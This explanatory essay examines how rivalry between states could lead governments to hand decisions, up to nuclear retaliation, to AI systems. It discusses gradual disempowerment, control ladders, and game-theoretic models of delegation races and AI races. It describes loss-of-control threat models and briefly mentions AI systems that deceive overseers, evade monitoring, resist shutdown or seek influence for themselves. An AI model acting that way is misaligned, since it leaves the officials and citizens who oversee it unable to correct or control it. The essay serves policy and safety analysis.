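# How competition between states could hand government decisions to AI and erode national control

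## What it means for a state to hand decisions to AI

A government delegates to AI when it lets an AI system make, formally or in practice, a decision that officials used to make. The decision can belong to any state function, such as commanding forces, drafting rules, awarding contracts or paying benefits. Governments usually delegate for ordinary reasons. Software can be faster or cheaper than the office it replaces, and sometimes more accurate.

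Rivalry between states can also lead a government to hand over more decisions than it would like, because it expects its rivals to do the same and fears falling behind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by an international group of experts, lists this pressure among the causes of what it terms "passive" loss of control. The fear is that many such steps, each defensible at the time, could leave a government unable to steer its own actions, even if no AI system became powerful enough to seize control.

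### Five degrees of delegation

Suppose a nuclear-armed country's satellite detects a heat plume near a rival's missile base. The plume may come from a missile, a civilian rocket or a burning fuel depot. If it is a missile, the government has about twenty-five minutes to respond. Its leader can wait for radar to confirm the launch, put bombers in the air, or fire back before anything lands. How much of this an AI system decides depends on how the country has set it up.

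At the lowest degree of delegation, the system only advises. It combines the satellite and radar data and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the attack is real. The duty officers recall that the rival had announced a civilian launch for that week, so they lower the estimate and draw up the options themselves.

When software gives ranked recommendations, it also supplies the options, such as bombers first, waiting second and retaliation third. Software that recommends or ranks actions but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system. The head of government can still do something that is not on the list, such as telephoning the rival's capital. With twenty minutes left, though, people will probably discuss only the listed options.

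When a person must approve the decision, the system selects one response and drafts the orders, but nothing happens until that person agrees. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop.

At the next step, the system acts unless a person intervenes, an arrangement called a human on the loop. The orders are the same, but they go out after four minutes unless an officer cancels them. In one respect this is the largest of the five steps, because it reverses the default. If the telephone line is dead or the officer hesitates, the attack now goes ahead, whereas before it would have been held back.

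Finally, a system can act without review. It detects, selects and executes, and officials read the log afterwards. People still play a part, since somebody wrote the rules in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop". People set the objectives and monitor aggregate performance, so they see any individual harm late. That delay may be tolerable in a benefits office, but a nuclear exchange would leave no aggregate performance to monitor.

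Engineers have drawn up similar ladders for commercial AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), but the rungs do not quite match. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the person's role, from "operator" up to "approver" and then "observer", who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts advice and recommendations on a single rung and has no separate place for the veto, but it adds a top rung for systems that can pass on part of their authority to other systems. In the missile case, a warning system on that rung could instruct a second system to ready the bombers, so an official who wanted to halt the process would have to know about both.

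A state can give AI different levels of autonomy for different decisions. It might let short-range interceptors fire without review and still require approval for retaliation. A single scale of autonomy also combines things that can vary separately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which draws on people's accounts of using AI agents in daily life and work, distinguishes how much of a task the AI performs, how far it directs the activity, and whether consequential actions stay subject to human approval or override. The people in the study were not officials, but the same distinctions apply to governments. A system that only gives advice performs very little of the task, but it may still direct nearly all of it if the officials it advises have no other source of information.

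### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right of officials to approve, change or stop a decision. Effective control is their practical ability to understand, change or stop it in time. The missile case shows how a government can lose effective control while keeping full formal control.

Suppose the country adopts the approval arrangement and passes a law that only the head of government may order retaliation. In the early years there are few alerts, analysts check each one against the raw data, and the system performs well. Over the following decade, more sensors feed the system and the alerts multiply, while the analysts who could read the raw data retire and nobody replaces them. The rival fields faster missiles, which cut the time for a decision from minutes to ninety seconds. The law hasn't changed, and the head of government can still refuse, but has no independent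 basis for doing so because the only account of what is happening comes from the system that drafted the order.

Having a person approve each decision is the strongest form of oversight and the slowest, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* it decays into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. Supervision with a veto saves time but depends on vigilance, which fades. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem even for office software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to discount evidence that contradicts it, makes both problems worse.

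*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and names four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. They must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their means must be varied enough to cope with whatever gets in the way, a property known in cybernetics as requisite variety. And the parts of the system must work towards compatible goals. In the country above, the law protects the ability to set goals, and the software's goals are right as far as anyone can tell. But the loop has failed because all sensing now runs through the software that officials are supposed to check, and the variety has failed because no other channel is left.

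By the same definition, delegating a decision does not always mean losing control. An interceptor that waits for human approval misses the missile, so a government that insists on approval has less control over whether its cities survive. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A defence ministry may reasonably give up control over each shot to keep control over the outcome of the battle. Delegation becomes a problem when the decision handed over also settles the higher-level question, as an order to retaliate does.

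A further objection is that ministers never had much effective control. They sign papers they have not read and rely on staff whose work they could not check. Chin and colleagues remark that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time. The objection is fair, and it means that the right comparison is with the minister's office before the AI system arrived, rather than with an ideal of informed command. Ministers could then question their staff, replace them, or seek a second opinion from people trained elsewhere. Whether they can still do so after delegating decisions to AI is a question of fact, and the answer will differ from one ministry to the next.

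How far states will move along the ladder is also uncertain. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift towards a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, discussing the energy industry, described working out how to "incrementally release the human". These are the expectations of people in technical fields, not observations of governments. In one defence-surveillance project in the study, however, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out a human on the loop regardless of what the software can do.

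### Who loses control, and to whom

Three different losses travel under the same name, and they call for different remedies.

Officials may lose control to AI systems, in the way just described. They hold the authority, and the software in practice settles the matter.

A state may lose control to the firms that supply it. Officials might understand their warning system and still depend on a company that can change the model overnight, raise the price or withdraw the service. This is a practical concern because a few companies dominate the market. The *International AI Safety Report* put the share of cloud computing held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67 per cent, and warned that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in many institutions at once. A government can end its dependence on a firm by building its own systems or nationalising the supplier, but neither would help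 a head of government who has ninety seconds to make a decision and one screen to base it on.

Finally, citizens may lose influence over their state. This can happen while officials fully control their software. That control can even be the cause, because a ruler who can run the police and the tax office with few people has fewer people to persuade. We distinguish such cases because, as Chin and colleagues argue, control is always relative to somebody, so the same arrangement can leave one group in control and another without it.

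What follows is mainly about officials losing control to AI systems. It discusses the other two where they cause this loss or result from it, as when a ministry cannot inspect a system because the supplier treats its workings as a trade secret.

### An abrupt failure or a slow transfer

On one account, a state could lose control gradually as people transfer decisions to AI one at a time, with no single date on which the government stopped being in charge. Researchers who extend this account to economies and culture as well as states call it gradual disempowerment. Much of the writing on loss of control instead describes a capability threshold, a level of AI ability beyond which control fails abruptly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces the threshold idea to the founding literature of AI safety, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not.

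*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, describes both an abrupt and a slow loss of control. In the abrupt case, an "intelligence recursion", AI systems take over AI research entirely and improve their successors faster than anyone can follow. In the slow case, an "erosion of control", a country makes "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", after which it can no longer remove AI from its armed forces without endangering itself. The two can also combine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft, where experience suggests that controls weaken unnoticed. Organisations grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, and operators' understanding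 of the system falls out of date. Then some event exposes several weaknesses at once, and an investigator who looks only at that event will mistake a slow loss for a sudden one.

Published definitions mostly describe an abrupt loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The report then discusses systems able to deceive their overseers, evade monitoring and resist shutdown, and sets passive loss of control aside in a footnote. The 2025 edition described the passive kind more fully, as decisions becoming too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people no longer overseeing them because they trust the results. Both can happen without any deception by the AI.

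The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description is broader, but a slow transfer of decisions to AI can still fall outside it. Officials may be able to shut a model down but not dare to, because the country's missile warning system would stop working. They would then have lost control of their defence policy even though they still controlled the model in the Code's sense.

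In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" based on these studies. They excluded passive and delegated loss of control, so their verdict is little evidence for or against a slow transfer of decisions to AI. For example, proving that AI systems will never deceive their operators would not return work to the analysts those systems had replaced.

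### Where slow transfer fits in a scale of severity

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have tried to bring order to these definitions by sorting losses of control by degree. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed the 12 on a chart with two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and drew three categories from it:

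- *Deviation* covers harm that is limited and easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. None of the 12 scenarios fell here.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fell here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, as in human extinction, and accounts for the remaining four.

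Parts of this account fit a slow transfer of decisions to AI well. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when control was lost. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and authority to cause a disaster once something triggers it. The country with the ninety-second decision is in this condition. Stix and colleagues list giving in to competitive pressure as one way to reach it.

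Other parts of the paper fit this kind of transfer poorly. The paper excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain for its method. It also uses the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so a transfer of authority that caused no economic damage would rate as neither severe nor persistent, even if it could never be undone. And it treats loss of control as implausible without a malfunction, although a slow transfer doesn't require one. If the warning system wrongly triggered a retaliation, the result would belong in one of the two upper categories. But the scale would record nothing for twenty years without a false alarm, even though the head of government could not have made an informed refusal in any of those years.

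A loss of control is worth measuring even while it harms nobody, because the government may later want something other than what the system delivers. A new government may want a different policy, or the rival may change its behaviour in a way that nobody foresaw, and by then the means of changing course may be gone.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead classifies loss of control by cause. It separates adversarial loss, where a system works against its operators, from accidental loss, which includes long overdependence on AI. Overdependence fits more naturally there. The paper's remedy for accidental loss, something like a circuit breaker, is less convincing for overdependence, because an overdependent society can no longer shut the systems off without serious harm.

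### Two terms from the study of rival states

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe and prompt them to respond. If the country above drops the approval stage so that it can survive a surprise attack, its rival has less time to correct a false alarm and a reason to drop its own approval stage. If both sides automate, they also risk a flash war, in which interacting systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene.

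Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without it, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Limits on delegating decisions to AI look especially hard to verify, because satellite photographs can't show the software settings and office habits that determine whether a launch order waits for a person's approval.

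## The argument that control can be lost one small step at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case for a slow loss of control. They apply it to economies, culture and states, and conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over all of them without any AI system seizing power. Restricted to states, the argument runs roughly as follows:

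1. States broadly serve the people who live in them, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep states in line deliberately, by voting and protesting. They also do it without trying, because a state cannot function unless people pay its taxes, serve in its army and staff its offices.
3. AI can increasingly do the work for which states have needed people.
4. States have strong incentives to use it for that work.
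5. As a state needs people less, it has less reason to serve them, and their votes and protests carry less weight.
6. The same thing is happening to the economy and to culture, so people cannot count on either to pull the state back.
7. People could therefore lose their influence over the state for good, even though no single step was decisive.

### Why states have needed people

The argument depends mainly on the claim that states serve their people largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need people to staff the secret police, and those people may refuse orders to shoot.

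The closest thing to a test of this argument is the rentier state, which lives off oil or other outside revenue instead of taxes. Such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Norway has had a great deal of oil money for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. A government that no longer needs taxpayers may become less accountable without losing all accountability.

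AI could reduce a state's dependence on people for revenue, security and legal work. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, tax revenue will come mainly from the firms that run them, and a healthy and educated population will add little to it. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls, but automated forces would do neither. Judges and clerks apply the law with some discretion, but if AI systems draft and interpret it, the law may become so complex that people can't use it without AI help.

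Citizens could lose influence over their state, and ministers could lose control of it too. Ministers have always relied on officials to tell them what is going on and to get things done, and the state would no longer need those officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. A parliament might need another AI system to check the answers.

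### Why governments would adopt AI anyway

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to delegate decisions to AI, including geopolitical competition and administrative efficiency. A state that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind a state that gives AI more power, so two rivals can each delegate even if both would prefer restraint. AI can also make administration more efficient because software works at all hours, applies a policy consistently, can put a new regulation into effect almost at once, and may in the long run cost less than civil servants.

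The remaining incentive is more control. AI systems do not take bribes, build a following or refuse orders for reasons of conscience, at least as long as someone keeps them under control. This will appeal most to a ruler who fears his own officials. A government could therefore start handing decisions to AI because it wanted more control.

Competition is the only pressure to hand decisions to AI that requires a rival. Two states that agreed to limit AI in government would still want cheaper administration and more obedient police, so an agreement might slow the process without ending it. Rivalry matters more when a government reconsiders. A country with no rivals could return to slower human administration by spending more money, whereas a country with rivals might also become less secure. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. If only some countries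 adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say.

### Prosperity without influence

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may live well. Crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue, but AI systems make the important decisions in ways that neither voters nor ministers can follow. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedoms. The state pursues its own survival, nobody can understand the laws they live under, and the government treats human decisions as a source of error and delay.

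Relative disempowerment is the more relevant outcome for a government that hands over its decisions one at a time, because it would look like success. Ministers open inquiries into failures, so few would investigate a tax office that was working better than ever.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that other institutions would correct a state that drifted away from its people. Institutions can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both law and public opinion. An attempted repair can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes people's wages and the state supports them from a tax on AI profits, they have an income but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Firms, ministries and households also all face pressure to adopt AI. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity is resilient partly because it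 has many institutions that fail for different reasons. A pressure that pushes them all the same way would remove some of that protection.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. If institutions influence each other, good ones should be able to repair bad ones. In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep each other in good order, given that they start that way. It is easy to imagine a country losing first its wages, then its independent press and then its elections, but also easy to imagine its voters noticing at the first stage. The paper he criticises does not show which is more likely.

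### An earlier account of gradual failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an earlier version of this argument. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that nobody intends, which he called "going out with a whimper". He argued that machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure but much worse at reaching the goals behind the measurements. A police force that uses it to reduce reported crime, for example, may end up suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and correct the targets, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to understand and correct. Some states try to stop, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

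He also described a loss of control with no visible disaster. As armies, police forces and ministries automate, control comes to depend on a complicated system, until one day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They discover that they now have only formal control. Trying to regain effective control may run into the same problem, because they would have to work through the same institutions.

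Christiano described what happens if researchers fail at alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. In his story, the systems pursue the wrong targets or seek influence for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked. Much of the later dispute is about whether this claim is true.

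### Ten steps of a fifth each

Small steps can add up. Suppose officials make all of a government's decisions, and each reform hands a fifth of their remaining decisions to AI. Officials keep 80 per cent of the decisions after the first reform, 64 per cent after the second, 51 per cent after the third and about 11 per cent after the tenth.

Nobody has to propose anything drastic. Each minister can truthfully tell parliament that officials will keep four-fifths of the decisions they make today. The steps also seem to get smaller, since the first reform moves twenty of every hundred original decisions to AI and the tenth moves fewer than three. Anyone who objects to the tenth reform will have to explain why it is worse than the nine already passed.

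The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all decisions as equally important. If a government delegates routine decisions first, the last 11 per cent might include war, taxation and the budget, and officials would have kept the control that matters most. But if AI systems supply the forecasts, options and legal advice for those decisions, officials control less than 11 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the government never takes decisions back. If, before each new reform, it reclaimed a tenth of everything it had delegated so far, officials would hold about 31 per cent of decisions after ten reforms, and their share would level off at about 29 per cent. Without reclaiming, their share would keep falling towards zero. So the argument depends heavily on whether governments can take decisions back.

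### Why steps are hard to take back

Skills can start to disappear before the software is ready. When people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. They describe it in firms, but an army has the same reason to stop training analysts. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines government around 2049, when officials come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive stage and delegate more of it to AI systems. Their capacity to deliberate then weakens until nobody can contest what the systems decide.

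*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of part of this process, in which one person takes advice from an AI system. It measures how much that person could still secure through their own choices, whatever the adviser said. Under the model's assumptions, this amount shrinks as the adviser's influence grows, even though the person's goals have not changed. A fixed cap on the influence limits this part of the loss. The model leaves out the possibility that advice changes what people want, and its setting of one adviser and one person is very different from a ministry with thousands of staff.

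Dismissing staff also makes it harder to reverse course. Some retired analysts may remember how to read raw sensor data, but their posts and training courses no longer exist, and the government has spent the savings. To go back safely, it would have to pay for the software and a new generation of analysts at the same time, perhaps for years.

Procedures also adapt to the speed of the machine. If a benefits office settles claims in seconds, landlords and banks come to expect payment the same day. In the missile case from the previous section, the rival has built its forces assuming that a response takes ninety seconds. Putting the analysts back would not restore the old situation, because the rival was slower then.

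The government also depends on the company that built the warning system, which has the code, the data and most of the engineers who understand them. To change suppliers, the government must keep the old system running until a replacement is ready.

Social scientists use the term lock-in for the general pattern in which a choice becomes hard to reverse because other people have built on it, even if it was never the best choice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges. In Britain, an 1846 act of parliament settled which track width would prevail. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its civil war, and the Union's victory helped one of them replace the others. But the American case also shows that a country can abandon expensive, entrenched systems after a large enough shock.

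Christiano also described a political obstacle to reversing the changes in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once a collection of AI systems has become much more powerful than people, he said, people have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from rolling the changes back. He said that by then almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that preferred to keep things as they were.

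Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be irreversible, but they give no example of a government that tried to take decisions back from software and failed. Governments sometimes bring outsourced services back in-house, usually at considerable cost. A safer conclusion is that these steps are expensive to reverse, and become more so the longer a government waits.

### When the AI is on the government's side

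Davidson thinks the loss of human decision-making might not be bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI system could govern better. Handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control over what happens to them, as an automatic interceptor does for a government under attack. Refusing to hand over those decisions could then be a serious mistake.

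In the comments under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, no particular person directs them, and the humans in office end up approving whatever the institution's interests require. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. This is a good answer, because a system has to be aligned to somebody, and a state consists of many people who want different things. It shows that solving the technical problem would leave open the political question of whom the systems should serve, though not that the outcome would be bad.

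Davidson's more damaging objection is that presidents and company heads should keep their influence if their AI systems are honest with them, even if ordinary citizens lose theirs. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time to coordinate. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

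Kulveit replied that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the name of the king, who has no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings did notice they were losing power, since Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. The objection is fair and suggests that rulers usually know when somebody is taking their power. It is less clear that they would notice if they were giving it away themselves, for good reasons, to something that never opposed them.

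One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that leaders who would all gain from cooperating still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously right way to do so. Leaders also tend to choose bad advisers even when good ones are available. If safe systems perform worse than unsafe ones, competition may stop leaders from using the safe ones, so a technical solution could exist and go unused.

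Davidson's critique seriously weakens the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it does less to weaken the narrower worry about governments. A head of government can lose effective control of nuclear retaliation while keeping nearly everything else, including a large fortune and a secure hold on office.

Davidson also argues that gradual problems leave time to respond. People have to prevent a coup in advance, but they would notice a slow loss of influence as it happened, and by then they would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. This seems right as long as people can see the loss and still have the staff to act on it, but neither is certain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, losses of control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. Christiano pointed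 out that a society good at fixing small failures may never get a warning from a medium-sized one.

Waiting would be more defensible if governments measured what they were delegating. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how large a role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how complex legislation has become, as a rough indicator of whether people can still understand it. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition even within military AI, so for now nobody can say with much confidence how far it has progressed in a given army.

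### Resistance and other brakes

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that control could be lost gradually but doubts that the loss would be smooth. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse it. They treat society as passive, although workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge rather than lose control uniformly, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers better, while China's ruling party can control how AI spreads.

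In the example of the ten reforms, resistance brings decisions back to humans, and even a modest amount changes the result a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt mainly to say that automated police could prevent it. This holds only if the police are automated before the public objects.

However, history offers only limited evidence that resistance works. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a suppressed uprising can entrench the order it was meant to overthrow. He also concedes that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and his account of lock-in implies that much would be difficult to undo by then.

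Rivalry between states complicates his point about divergence. If one country's citizens force it to slow down, its government will worry about the countries that did not. Differences between states can therefore produce the fear of falling behind that drives delegation. People are also more likely to resist what they can see. They will protest when software takes their jobs or stops their benefits, but few will protest about the default setting of a missile warning system. Jedlička's brakes are probably strongest in public administration and weakest in military command, where secrecy is normal and the rival is the main concern.

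### Cheap prediction and human judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reject the premise that AI makes people less necessary, at least in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the school beside it. When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, so it should increase demand for human judgement.

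They expect the effect to be strong in war because data there are scarce and unreliable, goals are hard to specify, and enemies change their behaviour once they learn what a system predicts well. They say earlier military technologies mostly moved people to other parts of the decision without removing them, and they expect AI to do the same. Even junior soldiers would have to understand local politics well enough to tell when a prediction no longer fits. *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), their later journal article, defends the same conclusion.

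Their argument applies to less of what governments do than it may seem to. They expect full automation of many tasks where data are plentiful and goals are clear, such as logistics and administration, and much of government work fits that description. They also note that if people can spell out their judgement in advance, one decision can govern many cases. This encourages organisations to concentrate authority at the top and let machines carry out the rest.

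Whether the argument holds for command depends partly on how far AI can take over judgement as well as prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about machine learning as a prediction tool and set aside the prospect of machines that match the human mind. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will increasingly reason about when and how to use a prediction, which is much of what Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people. AI systems have moved in that direction since 2020 and now draft plans and carry out long tasks. They still have no authority to decide what a country should value, but officials can let them do so by default.

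A second difficulty is that human judgement can be valuable even when no one has time to use it. Few judgements matter more than whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet the head of government in the missile case has almost no time to make one. Goldfarb and Lindsay call automation risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine will act confidently on a bad prediction. Nuclear warning fits that description well, since there has never been a nuclear missile attack from which a system could learn. Their analysis is a strong reason to keep people in that decision, but a government that expects its rival to respond in seconds may still remove them.

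## Why rivals might delegate against their own interest, and how a flash war would unfold

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two rival states can both delegate decisions to AI even though each would prefer restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this could happen even if both governments reason correctly.

Suppose two rival states must each choose between letting officers decide when to fire and delegating those decisions to AI. If both keep officers in charge, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one delegates, its forces react faster and it scores 2, while its slower rival scores −5. If both delegate, neither gains an edge and both risk a war that nobody chose, so each scores −3.

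If its rival holds, a government gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding. If its rival delegates, it gets −3 by delegating and −5 by holding. Delegating is better either way, so both states delegate and end up at −3 when they could both have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. Even a government with no wish to get ahead would delegate for fear of being the slower side.

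*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds the same dilemma in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses to make its systems safer therefore loses security at once if its rival carries on, while the danger from unsafe systems lies in the future. The result depends heavily on this measure, under which a country could count as secure even after losing control of its own AI.

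*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, applies the dilemma to weapons. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiating with a rival over autonomous strike drones must either accelerate or accept limits. Grok 4.1 Fast's answer was to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5's was to accept limits, so the advice a government got from an AI model might depend on which company supplied the model.

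### When delegation endangers the delegator

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a lone delegator comes out ahead. But its software might fire on a neutral ship or turn a border incident into a war, and both states would suffer from that war. Suppose these dangers take three more points from each state whenever anyone delegates:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | With the extra danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 each | 0 each |
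| Only one delegates | delegator 2, slower rival −5 | delegator −1, slower rival −8 |
| Both delegate | −3 each | −6 each |

A state now does best to hold if its rival holds (0 rather than −1), but still does best to delegate if its rival delegates (−6 rather than −8). Mutual holding and mutual delegation can therefore both last, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should hold only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, because at exactly two-thirds both choices give the same average score, about −2.7.

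The greater the danger from delegation, the less a government needs to trust its rival before holding back becomes the better choice. If delegation took away ten extra points instead of three, the government would need to be only a little more than one-fifth sure that its rival would hold back. But if the rival has already delegated, delegating is the better response however great the shared danger, because the danger exists whatever the government does and holding back would also make it slower.

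*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma of this kind. States have a strategic reason to race only if winning would bring a decisive military advantage, and those are the conditions in which war and loss of control are most likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing may not serve its own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, using a model in which players who fear coming second race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the two-state game, racing is the better choice for a government that is sure its rival will race, but not for one that trusts its rival to hold back. Much of the dispute is therefore about what governments expect of each other,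 which no model can determine.

The danger might instead arise only when both sides delegate, because it comes from two automated systems reacting to each other. Suppose a lone delegator still scores 2 and its slower rival −5, but both score −6 if both delegate. Each state then wants to be the only one that delegates, but would rather hold back if its rival has already delegated. In this game of chicken, the state that commits first wins, which is worrying because it gives each state a reason to hurry and to make its decision hard to reverse. A flash war requires two automated sides, so it fits this version better than the trust dilemma.

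### Repeating the choice

Rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that delegates today will face its rival's response. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each refrains from delegating as long as the other does. If one delegates, the other responds by delegating permanently. Whether this strategy deters delegation depends on the discount factor, the weight a government gives to next year's score relative to this year's. At a discount factor of 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine today.

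If the rival spots the cheating after one year, the cheat gains 2 once and then loses 3 every year afterwards. Writing δ for the discount factor, cheating does not pay if

2 ≤ 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …

which holds when δ is at least 0.4. If the rival takes four years to notice, the cheat collects 2 in each of those years before the losses begin. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, so δ must be about 0.8. A government whose discount factor was 0.7 would keep to a limit if cheating came to light within two years, but not if it took three.

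The discount factor must also account for the chance that the rivalry will end. A leader who expects a decisive war within months has little reason to care how the rival will respond in three years. Restraint is therefore weakest in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

Permanent punishment also means that a single false accusation ends the arrangement. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance that one side would wrongly accuse the other, the arrangement would last twenty years on average before both sides delegated, even if neither had cheated. A milder punishment would let the arrangement survive more mistakes but would deter less cheating.

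*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a similar choice for an agreement on AI development. In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and the value of cheating depends on the first cheater's chance of winning the race that follows. If cheating is detected quickly, that chance might be close to one-half. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0. Cheating is worth at most 1, and less if the race carries any risk of catastrophe, so it is not worthwhile. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 90 per cent, cheating is worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 44 per cent.

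### Models of an AI race

The two-state game offers only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how much risk to take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At the maximum of 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

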